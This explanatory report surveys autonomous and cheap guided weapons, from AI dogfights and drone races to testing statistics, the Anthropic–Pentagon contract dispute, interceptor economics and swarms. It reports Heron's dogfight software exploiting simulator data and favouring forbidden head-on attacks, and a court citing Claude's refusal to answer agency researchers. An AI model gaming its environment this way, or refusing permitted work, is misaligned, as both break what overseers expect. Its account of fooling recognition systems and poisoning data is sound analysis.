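Air combat moved from simulation to real aircraft more quickly. In August 2020 software from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA. The simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out by eye and radar. The software also favoured head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid for human pilots because of the collision risk.

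In December 2022 AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and in September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

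Of the three, drone racing uses hardware closest to that of a cheap weapon. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their drone Swift had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It carried its own camera and a small Nvidia computer. It lost four races after colliding with the other drone, two after hitting a gate, and four because it was slower. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera and reaching almost 96 kilometres an hour.

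These results are strong evidence that a small onboard computer can fly as well as a good pilot. But in each contest the organisers set a clear goal, and in the air contests the software could practise in simulation as often as its designers liked. Nobody disguised the gates, and none of the machines had to decide whether an object was a legitimate target.

### What fits on the drone

Language models improved a great deal in 2025 and 2026, but the leading ones run in data centres. A rough calculation shows why a drone can't simply carry one. A model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) is small by current standards. If it divides each picture into 1,000 pieces, it needs about two operations per parameter for each piece, or 14 trillion operations per picture. The Hailo-8 chip, at its advertised 26 trillion operations a second, would take more than half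 a second, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres. The model would also need several gigabytes of fast memory.

A small network that only finds and labels objects might need nine billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, that is about 1 per cent of the same chip's advertised speed. For this narrow job, the processor is now less of an obstacle than distance, weather and whether the training pictures resemble what the drone will meet.

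Before a drone takes off, large models can label hours of footage and generate pictures of vehicles under unusual netting for its training, and can help programmers write its guidance software. Progress in data centres therefore probably improves the software that runs on a drone's small chip, but a language model's benchmark score doesn't measure how much.

The best public evidence about small chips in 2026 is still Ukraine's September trial of guided drones, in which a person chose the target. No government seems to have published a comparable trial in which drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

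### Weapons that led nowhere

Some weapons that could search for targets on their own never had a second generation. Scharre lists three American examples, Tacit Rainbow and LOCAAS, which the Pentagon cancelled, and an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile. In the 1980s, this Tomahawk could fly beyond the horizon and search for a ship that had moved since launch. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s, partly because commanders could not be confident that it would find the right ship.

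But a cancelled programme doesn't prove that the technology had reached a limit. Demand for an anti-ship missile of that kind fell when the Soviet navy ceased to be a threat. In 2018, after a gap of a couple of decades, the American military fielded a new one, LRASM, which uses its own sensors to find a designated ship among others even if jamming cuts its links. People choose its target in advance. The history of these missiles therefore supports expecting such weapons to improve, but not on any particular timetable.

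### Cummings on skill and judgement

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, made a more specific objection in a chapter she first published in January 2017 and that appears in Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018). She adapted a scheme by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen that sorts human behaviour into levels:

- **Skills** are quick, practised responses, such as holding an aircraft level.
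- **Rules** are procedures, such as the checklist for an engine fire.
- **Knowledge** is what people use when no rule fits and they have to imagine how each option would turn out.
- **Expertise** is fast, sound judgement when much is uncertain.

Her example of the third level is the airliner captain who lost both engines over New York in 2009 and chose to land on the Hudson River. She argued that machines do well at skills because sensors show at once whether an action worked, and that they can often follow rules. But uncertainty grows at each level, and she thought that software that learns from data copes badly with anything its designers did not foresee. A drone might reliably strike a fixed target on a military base, but she said it could not determine from live video that it had found a particular person and that a weapon would kill nobody else.

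The contests fit her scheme well, since racing and dogfighting depend mostly on skill. But some of her evidence is out of date. She cited programs that identified objects with 60 to 70 per cent accuracy when choosing among 1,000 categories, and by 2022 the best networks exceeded 90 per cent on the standard test of that kind. Language models now solve many problems for which nobody gave them a rule, so her broad claim that such software cannot generalise looks too strong. No public test result yet contradicts her narrower claim about a drone identifying a person.

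Her critics can say that she sets the standard too high, because the alternative to a machine is often a tired operator looking at a bad picture. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. They believed it was an attacking fighter descending towards them, although the ship's computer system had correctly recorded it climbing. A machine that errs less often than people could save lives even if it sometimes makes mistakes no person would make.

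That is a good reply where software would replace the operator. When the radio link works, though, the army can use software to point out the truck and a person to look at it. The person has to pay attention. Cummings mentions the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was watching her phone.

Another reply is that armies can give autonomous weapons tasks that need little judgement, as the designers of the Phalanx and the Harpy did. A weapon that looks for warships or active radars is also less likely to mistake a family's car for a target. Accepting this reply means accepting part of Cummings's case, because autonomous weapons could then become very good against ships, radars, aircraft and perhaps tanks while remaining poor at telling which people they may lawfully attack.

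### An enemy who changes the picture

An enemy will change its behaviour to defeat an autonomous weapon, whereas a desert doesn't change to stop a car. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a DARPA exercise in which engineers spent days training a camera system to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, so it missed all eight Marines, though a child would have noticed them.

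Unfamiliar surroundings can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. ARI warns that a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would work less well over Germany or Russia, and could give wrong answers with high confidence. An enemy can also corrupt the training data or design a pattern that the network misclassifies. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a system that works very well in testing may fail, because "we don't know what the enemy is going to do".

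Software can change too, often faster than an army can repaint its vehicles, and one update can reach thousands of drones. The outcome depends on which side adapts faster. If the enemy changes its disguises every 30 days and developers need ten days to collect footage, retrain the network and install it, the drones are out of date a third of the time, rising to five-sixths if the developers need 25 days. Faster processors shorten only the retraining. Finding out that the enemy has changed something may take longer than retraining, particularly when drones that have lost their links can't report why they missed.

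### Three thousand clean trials

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen. Allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions in the campaign, so such errors were extremely rare, but nobody considered them acceptable. Singer also cited a South African anti-aircraft gun that fired out of control in 2007 and killed nine soldiers. He blamed a software glitch, though the cause may have been mechanical.

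Rare errors are difficult to measure. Suppose a weapon makes a serious mistake with probability *p* in each attack. The chance of no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
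|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,500 |

The best result any company could achieve in the Ukrainian trial was three hits in three attempts, which would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even at 0.1 per cent, an army that launched 100,000 such attacks a month would have 100 failures a month.

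Cheap weapons cost less to test. Destroying 3,000 guided drones at $600 each would cost $1.8 million, whereas 3,000 missiles at $1 million each would cost $3 billion. Testers could also fly many of the drones without explosives and reuse them. It is harder to make the trials represent the war. From 3,000 attacks on the same truck in the same dry field, testers would learn almost nothing about how the weapon handles snow, smoke or a tractor covered by a tarpaulin. If the weapon must be safe in ten different settings, each setting needs 3,000 trials without a failure.

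Those trials also test only one version of the software against one set of tricks, so strictly speaking the count starts again after every update or new decoy. A team that updates every two weeks would have to run more than 200 trials a day to keep up. Replaying stored video makes this much easier, since a computer can test a new version against thousands of old attacks overnight. But the video includes only what a camera has already recorded, so it can't be used to test the software against decoys that haven't appeared yet.

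A lower standard would require fewer trials. If human crews made the same mistake in 1 per cent of attacks, about 300 trials without that mistake would be enough to show that the machine was no worse. Testers would first have to measure the crews' error rate under the same conditions, and armies rarely publish such figures. Machines may also make the same mistake together. Scharre points out that a fault in one machine can exist in every copy, whereas a large group of human operators will not all mistake the same tractor for a launcher at once.

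### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill politicians and students with small explosive charges. Russell says at the end that the film shows the result of combining existing technologies.

Paul Scharre, who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, replied a month later. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he calls the film "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes four assumptions he considered questionable to fanciful: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch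 large coordinated attacks with them. He accepted that terrorists could make crude versions, and thought a ban would not stop them.

In January 2018, Russell and three colleagues replied that a few people could launch unlimited numbers of weapons that need no individual supervision, which would make them "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction" (quoted in bitwrench, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018). They added that the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan, was already in mass production. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* likewise argues that the harm depends on the number of weapons, not the number of operators.

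Russell's group was right that states would mass-produce small, cheap, lethal drones. But nearly all of them still need a pilot, so the number of operators limits how many can fly at once. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks and used them to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. The attack looked a little like the film, but President Zelenskyy said it had used as many operators as drones.

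Both sides were partly right about defences. Scharre had said that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the film's drones, and both armies in Ukraine now hang nets over roads and fit cages to vehicles. But drones still cause enormous losses, and onboard guidance and fibre-optic cables have made jamming, a countermeasure Scharre listed, less effective.

Insurgents and criminal gangs have used modified commercial drones many times, as Scharre expected, but no terrorist group is publicly known to have carried out a mass attack with drones that select their own targets. This supports his view so far, though it would be stronger evidence if states had already built such weapons in quantity and kept them secure. The two sides also disagree about whether a ban would work, which remains untested because states have not agreed on one.

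### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By 2026, whether AI was ready for such weapons had become part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic was one of four companies that signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

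In its February statement, Anthropic said that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". But it also called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical". It offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but says the Pentagon did not accept. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to unrestricted use.

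The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the reply of Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, who said the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance. He called access for all lawful purposes a "simple, common-sense request" and said refusing it could endanger operations and troops. If he meant weapons with any degree of autonomy, his statement about them is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own directive and its budget request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. He may have meant only weapons with no human involvement.

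On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first was unlawful and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

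The appeals court held that the law did not require bad motives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), and it did not find that Anthropic had any. It relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear a refusal during combat. Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability. Anthropic worried that Claude would attack the wrong thing, and the Pentagon worried that Claude or Anthropic would refuse to help. Neither has published tests of how a Claude model performs when it selects targets for a weapon.

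In November the Pentagon's Emil Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. That is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, since engineers could use a model to help design a missile without letting it choose a target. OpenAI also sets limits. It says its Pentagon contracts bar using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though the contracts may define this restriction more narrowly than the company's summary suggests.

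Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects them to agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but they had announced no decision by early December.

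The dispute is only weak evidence about future weapons. Claude is a large language model, while the software in a guided drone is usually a small vision network, so doubts about one don't necessarily apply to the other. Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep the Pentagon as a customer, which makes its doubts about its own product more credible. But Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, so the company also gained something from its stand.

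### How to tell growth from a plateau

The contests and the objections leave three possibilities: autonomous weapons may keep improving at most tasks, level off, or become excellent at some tasks and stay poor at others. Early results look much the same in all three cases. Suppose a drone picks the wrong target in 10 per cent of attacks. If that rate halves every two years, it will be 5 per cent after two years and 2.5 per cent after four, but will take about 13 years to reach 0.1 per cent. If camouflage and poor pictures keep the rate above 3 per cent, and only the excess halves every two years, it will be 6.5 per cent after two years and 4.75 per cent after four. Telling these two cases apart would take roughly 1,400 trials at the two-year mark, or about 400 at the four-year mark.

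An army could measure this by repeating one demanding trial every year, using decoys, jamming and civilian vehicles that the developers had not seen before. Outsiders could observe other signs.

| What to observe | Steady growth | Levelling off | Progress in some tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets in a yearly trial with new decoys | Falls by a similar fraction each year | Stops falling | Falls for ships and radars, but hardly for people |
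| Performance after the enemy changes its disguises | Drops less each time | Drops as much as before | Drops mainly on land and in towns |
| Time needed to retrain and test an update | Shrinks | Stays the same | Shrinks only where targets are distinctive |
| What crews do when a drone can search by itself | Leave the mode on in more and more places | Switch it off after trying it | Use it at sea and against air defences |

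The crews' behaviour may be the most useful evidence, because they see failures that manufacturers don't advertise. But it can mislead, since a desperate army may use a mode it knows is unreliable, and a cautious one may leave a good mode off for legal reasons. If crews with working radio links began to let drones choose targets among civilian traffic, and independent observers found no more mistakes than when pilots chose, that would be strong evidence for the first-generation argument. Wider use against ships and radars would be much weaker evidence, because the Harpy could already hunt radars around 1990.

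## What would cheap, numerous, self-guiding weapons change in war?

A cheap weapon that reliably hits what someone points it at can change a war even if it judges targets poorly. An army needs fewer weapons for each target and can afford to attack many more targets. Air forces saw the first of these effects when they moved from unguided bombs to guided ones and needed fewer bombs for each target.

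### From 648 bombs to two

In *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* (1995), the American historian Richard Hallion compared unguided and guided bombing of a power station measuring 400 by 500 feet. In the Second World War, 108 B-17 bombers carrying 1,080 airmen had to drop 648 bombs for a 96 per cent chance of hitting it twice. In the 1991 Gulf War, one aircraft with a crew of one or two could do the same with two laser-guided bombs.

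The second figure is for an attack in which everything works. In its 1997 evaluation of the Gulf War air campaign, the US General Accounting Office examined a sample of targets attacked with laser-guided bombs and found that aircraft had dropped about four on each, still far fewer than 648.

Because guided bombs were expensive to use, they didn't lead to larger air forces. Each one needed a jet costing tens of millions of dollars and a crew to aim it, so commanders mostly saved them for bridges, bunkers and aircraft shelters. Fewer than one in ten of the bombs that American aircraft dropped in 1991 were guided.

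Few commanders would send a jet after two men in a trench, but many would send a $500 drone with a $100 guidance module. Cheap guidance reduces the number of weapons needed for each target, but it also increases the number of targets worth attacking. In Ukraine the second effect has been much larger.

Numbers also help an attacker to overwhelm defences. Suppose a base has *m* interceptors ready, each stops a drone with probability *q*, and the attacker sends *N* drones. Once *N* exceeds *m*, the number that get through is

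N − qm

If a defender has 100 interceptors that work four times in five, an attack by 100 drones gets 20 through. An attack by 150 gets 70 through, because the defender has no interceptors left for the last 50. By buying 50% more drones, the attacker gets three and a half times as many through.

### Augustine's single aircraft

Crewed aircraft, by contrast, have become more expensive. In the 1980s the American aerospace executive Norman Augustine noticed that the price of a combat aircraft was rising about fourfold every ten years, much faster than the budget for buying it. He joked that by 2054 the whole US defence budget would buy one aircraft, which the Air Force and Navy would have to share.

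At that rate, an aircraft becomes 16 times as expensive in 20 years. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the price of a fixed amount of computing falls by a factor of about 1,000 over the same period.

Aircraft prices rise as Augustine's law describes because air forces want each new aircraft to fly further, be harder to detect and carry more sensors than the last, not because engineering requires it. Prices can fall when production grows, as the F-35A's did in the late 2010s, to around $80 million. Drones can become expensive in the same way as crewed aircraft. The Reaper costs about $30 million, and Russia has started putting jet engines on drones that were valued mainly for being cheap.

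Russia's bombing of Ukraine has shifted heavily towards cheap weapons. According to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones for every missile. The Shahed is an Iranian-designed propeller drone that Russia now builds itself, with a range of about 2,000 kilometres.

The missiles may still have delivered more explosive. If a tenth of the drones arrived with 50 kilograms each, they delivered about 27 tonnes. The missiles delivered about 50 tonnes if half of them arrived with a typical 450-kilogram warhead. But drones also wear out air defence crews, clutter radar screens and help missiles get through, so their share of the explosive understates how useful they are to Russia.

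### What it costs to stop a drone

Cost exchange compares what an attacker spends on a weapon with what the defender spends to stop it. The simplest version is

R = cᵢ / (q × cₐ)

where cᵢ is the price of an interceptor, q is its chance of success and cₐ is the price of the attacking drone. If R is above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker.

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses a cost of $35,000 per Shahed; estimates range from $20,000 to $80,000. The Sting, a small Ukrainian drone that rams other drones, costs about $2,500, according to Just Security. Delo.ua, a Ukrainian business site, reports a claimed price of under $10,000 for the Griffen, a jet-powered interceptor, and a price ceiling of $20,000 for two small missiles that Ukrainian companies are developing. The newest American Patriot missile, the PAC-3 MSE, costs $4 million. The success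 rates in the table are assumptions that favor the Patriot.

| Interceptor | Price | Assumed success | Cost per Shahed stopped | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sting drone | $2,500 | 50% | $5,000 | 0.14 |
| Griffen jet drone | $10,000 | 50% | $20,000 | 0.57 |
| Small missile at the price ceiling | $20,000 | 50% | $40,000 | 1.1 |
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $4,000,000 | 100% | $4,000,000 | 114 |

A raid by 100 Shaheds costs Russia $3.5 million. Stopping 90 of them costs $450,000 with Stings or $360 million with Patriots. Stopping a Shahed with Stings costs less than the Shahed itself unless Ukraine has to use more than 14 Stings to do it.

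Interceptor prices leave out much of the cost of air defence. According to Delo.ua, a full account would add a share of the cost of radars, communications, training and round-the-clock crews, then divide the total by the number of drones stopped. The public figures are not sufficient for this calculation. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of ammunition alone at $2,000 to $4 million per Russian jet drone stopped, depending on the weapon.

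Comparing an interceptor's cost with that of its target can also lead a defender to the wrong decision. In the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, Peter Mitchell, an American air defence officer, argues that defenders should instead compare the interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents. If a drone has an even chance of destroying a $20 million transformer, the expected loss is $10 million, so a $4 million missile is worth firing. Mitchell agrees that nobody should routinely use such missiles on cheap drones, but he fears that people will also apply that reasoning to ballistic missiles, which cheap interceptors cannot catch.

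He is right about the comparison, but it assumes there will be another missile for the next attack. When missiles are scarce, the number left matters more to a defender than their price. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin built roughly 600 PAC-3 missiles in 2025, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. Ukraine's President Zelenskyy told the BBC in November 2026 that the shortage was costing lives, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones*. Firing a Patriot at a drone may save a transformer today but leave a city without protection from a ballistic missile next week.

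### The argument over "precise mass"

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, argued in *The Future of Warfare: Small, Many, Smart vs. Few & Exquisite?* (2014) that many cheap, smart weapons would beat a few superb ones. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on drone policy at the Pentagon, made a similar case in *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024). Armed forces used to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. Horowitz thinks that cheap sensors, commercial manufacturing and AI now let them have many accurate weapons, and that this ability is spreading to countries and groups that could never afford an air force.

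Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, is the best-known sceptic. He argues that armies since the First World War have survived ever deadlier weapons by using cover, hiding, spreading out and moving in small groups under supporting fire. Deadlier weapons mostly harm armies that do this badly. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023) he compared losses in Ukraine with those in earlier wars and found them less unusual than they looked. At Amiens in August 1918, for example, Britain lost the use of 98 per cent of its tanks in four days, many of them through breakdowns.

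Antonio Calcara and four co-authors reached a similar conclusion about air warfare in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), which describes the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh as a contest between hiders and finders. Drones did well against old or badly run air defences but, like other aircraft, suffered heavy losses where defenders used modern radars, missiles and jammers together.

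Both sides of the debate agree that drones kill a great many people, but they disagree about whether the people under attack can adapt without giving up more than they can bear.

Spreading out protects soldiers well against artillery. If a shell kills or wounds anyone within an area of 500 square metres, and there is one soldier for every 1,000 square metres, each shell causes 0.5 casualties on average. With one soldier for every 10,000 square metres, the average falls to 0.05. But a drone that hits three times in ten causes 0.3 casualties per attack in both cases, as long as it can find somebody.

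Against cheap guided weapons, spreading out helps mainly by making soldiers harder to find, since even an isolated soldier is now worth attacking. Cover and concealment are still valuable. Biddle's argument is weaker here than it was for shells, but it is far from refuted, because a drone still has to find a soldier before it can hit him.

### Interceptors, then jets

Drones fly most strike missions on both sides, and ordinary vehicles can hardly operate near the trenches. This supports an important part of Hammes and Horowitz's argument. Biddle can reply that both armies have adapted by spreading out, going underground and putting up nets, and that after nearly five years drones have not won the war for either side. But an attacker who adapts this way can move only in twos and threes, and so gains ground slowly.

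The early history of the war also supports Calcara and colleagues. Ukraine's Turkish-built Bayraktar TB2s destroyed Russian columns in the first weeks of the invasion, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. But a TB2 costs millions of dollars, while the drones that replaced it cost hundreds, so an army can keep using the cheaper drones even if it loses most of them.

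Russia's bombing campaign is a better test, because Ukraine publishes figures for it. By spring 2026 Ukraine was using interceptor drones on a large scale (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). Interceptors made nearly 55 per cent more combat flights in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russian launches reached 2,500 in one week of May and then fell.

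Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine stopped a smaller share of drones than before, and interceptor crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for them.

Ukraine's interception rate has since partly recovered. By late September, Ukraine was stopping 55 per cent of jet drones, according to Zoria (2026) in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. The Ukrainian military reported stopping 66 per cent of jet drones and 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds in October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026*. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* puts the rates for 22 to 28 November at 77 per cent for jet drones and 91 per cent for other types.

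In October a jet drone was about three times as likely to get through as an ordinary one (34 per cent against 11), so on that measure it was worth up to three times the price. By late November the ratio had fallen to two and a half. Even so, Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jet drones got past Ukraine's defences that week, compared with roughly 70 others.

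All these figures come from one side in the war, the Ukrainian military. They count jammed drones as stopped, and a drone that wasn't stopped may still have missed its target. The November figure for other types also includes unarmed decoys, which makes the defence look more effective than it was. But the military had no obvious reason to invent a poor result in the summer, so the fall and recovery are probably real.

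Ukraine claims to have shot down 7,225 of 7,947 Lancet and Molniya attack drones near the front between 29 October and 4 November. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) presents this as a challenge to the idea that such weapons can replace artillery. The prices it gives suggest that good defences may make moderately priced drones too expensive to use against most targets, while the cheapest remain worth using. If 91 per cent are shot down, Russia has to launch about 11 for each one that gets through. At $1,500 apiece, 11 Molniyas cost about $16,500, which is a bargain if one hits a vehicle. At up to $68,000 apiece, 11 Lancets cost up to about $750,000, which is hard to justify except against an air defence system or something equally valuable.

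Both camps can find support in this record. Every new type of drone has lost some of its effect within months, as the sceptics would expect. But the defender had to build an industry to counter each one, and the attacker responded with a faster weapon.

### When both sides have the same weapons

A technology that makes every army deadlier doesn't necessarily help any of them to win. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester produced a simple model of this during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of weapons on each side, and *a* and *b* the rates at which each weapon destroys enemy weapons. Losses then follow

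dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

and side A wins if

aA² > bB²

If cheap guidance doubles both *a* and *b*, the inequality doesn't change, so the same side wins in half the time. If only one side gets the better weapon, the balance shifts in that side's favor.

In the model, doubling the number of weapons quadruples a side's strength, while doubling the quality of each weapon only doubles it. This makes large numbers attractive, but the result holds only if every weapon can find a target, and most can't when the enemy's soldiers are hidden.

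Two sides with the same weapons may not benefit equally. Attackers on the ground have to leave cover and cross open terrain, where drones can see them, while defenders can stay hidden. Hammes concluded in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021) that the new weapons would make ground attacks much harder, and the slow fighting in Ukraine since 2023 fits that conclusion well. At long range the weapons help the attacker, because a refinery or power station can't hide or move.

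A side can also gain by being first. Russia's jets were successful for several months before Ukraine began to catch up, and Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate them. Ukraine had a lead with interceptors in the spring. Such leads can matter a great deal to the people being bombed, even if neither side keeps one for long.

Cheap weapons also help forces that previously had no means of precision strike. If a rich state was once the only side with that ability, it loses some of its advantage when its enemies buy drones, even if it buys better ones. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that $100,000 drones had destroyed radars worth millions in the fighting with Iran.

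### How many weapons can one person approve?

Large numbers put pressure on the human role even if nobody sets out to remove it. Suppose one person supervises *k* weapons, each attack takes *d* seconds to approve, and all the decisions fall within a window of *w* seconds. The person can approve every attack only if

k × d ≤ w

Beyond that point some weapons receive no answer in time, however skilled or conscientious the supervisor is.

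For a drone with onboard recognition, the window is roughly the time between recognising a target and reaching it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. The table assumes that a person needs six seconds to look at a picture and decide, and that all the drones find targets at the same time.

| Distance at which software recognises the target | Window | Weapons one person can approve | People needed for 100 drones |
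|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 11 seconds | 1 | 100 |
| 1 kilometre | 36 seconds | 6 | 17 |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds | 12 | 9 |

Better sensors make human control easier because they give the operator more time to decide. A weapon that can circle while it waits for the operator's answer has the same effect.

An army that wants a person to approve every interception needs enough staff for the busiest minutes of a raid. In the last full week of November, Russia launched about 273 long-range drones a day, an average of one every five minutes across the whole of Ukraine. One person could in principle approve every interception at that rate, but attackers bunch their drones together to overwhelm the defence.

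Armies have other ways to satisfy the inequality, but most of them weaken the decision. Cutting *d* from six seconds to two lets one person supervise three times as many weapons, but two seconds may be too short to notice an ambulance. Approving a whole column of vehicles at once is quick and often reasonable, but then nobody looks separately at a civilian bus in the column. If weapons can attack unless the supervisor objects, each target still takes as long to examine, and the attack goes ahead when the supervisor runs out of time.

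Human approval is hardest to arrange for defenders, who don't choose when the attack comes. Autonomy is also easiest to accept in defense, because an interceptor drone aims at another machine and not at a person. In attacks on the ground, the attacker can usually send fewer weapons at a time, so if an army says it has no time for human approval, its own plan is often the reason.

Having enough operators doesn't help if jamming cuts the link between them and their weapons. In Ukraine today, jamming is a more common problem than a shortage of operators, since most FPV drones already have one each.

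### Swarms and the software behind them

The drones in a swarm divide up the work among themselves, so fewer are wasted on targets that others are already attacking. If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, the chance that none of them picks a given target is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so on average they attack only six or seven targets. If they can tell one another what they have chosen, they attack all ten.

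Drones need a link to coordinate with each other, and an enemy can jam it, although a short link between neighbouring drones is harder to jam than a long one to an operator. They also need a rule for what to do when a neighbour goes silent, because it may have hit its target or been shot down on the way.

In 2016 American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation without a leader. A Chinese state company flew 119 the following year. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier controlled more than 200. One soldier could not approve 200 separate attacks quickly, since even two seconds on each would take nearly seven minutes.

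The swarms used in combat have been much smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones, one scouting and two dropping bombs. People still chose the target, and the drones worked out the timing and order of the strikes. Most definitions would count this as a swarm, though it is smaller than the mass attack the word suggests.

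The more developed technology is software on the ground that coordinates drones and their human crews. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone, and its Delta system stops them from getting in one another's way. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, it has since gained live video with AI analysis, identification of friend and foe, and secure messaging, mostly because units at the front asked for them. Russia's closest equivalents are Glaz/Groza, which also grew from the needs of drone units, and a newer state system called Svod.

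The United States has several such programs. The Pentagon made one, the Maven Smart System, a permanent program in March 2026, but CSIS says it was built for intelligence and targeting and cannot direct thousands of drones in real time. Each service is still developing its own alternative. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, told senators that, unlike the American systems, Delta connected every Ukrainian drone, sensor and weapon in a single network.

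Coordinating software may give an advantage, but an enemy can imitate it far more easily than a bomb that requires enriched uranium. Russia and Ukraine both had working systems within a few years, and Russia started copying the features it admired in Ukraine's Delta. CSIS therefore seems to exaggerate when it compares the advantage of building the best such software first to that of building the first nuclear weapon.

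### What governments are paying for

The Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, about 240 times the group's 2026 budget, and wants up to five years to spend it.

Congress has not approved the request. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that the administration put $53.6 billion for drones into a separate $350 billion package. The package would have used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. By early December the package appeared unable to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

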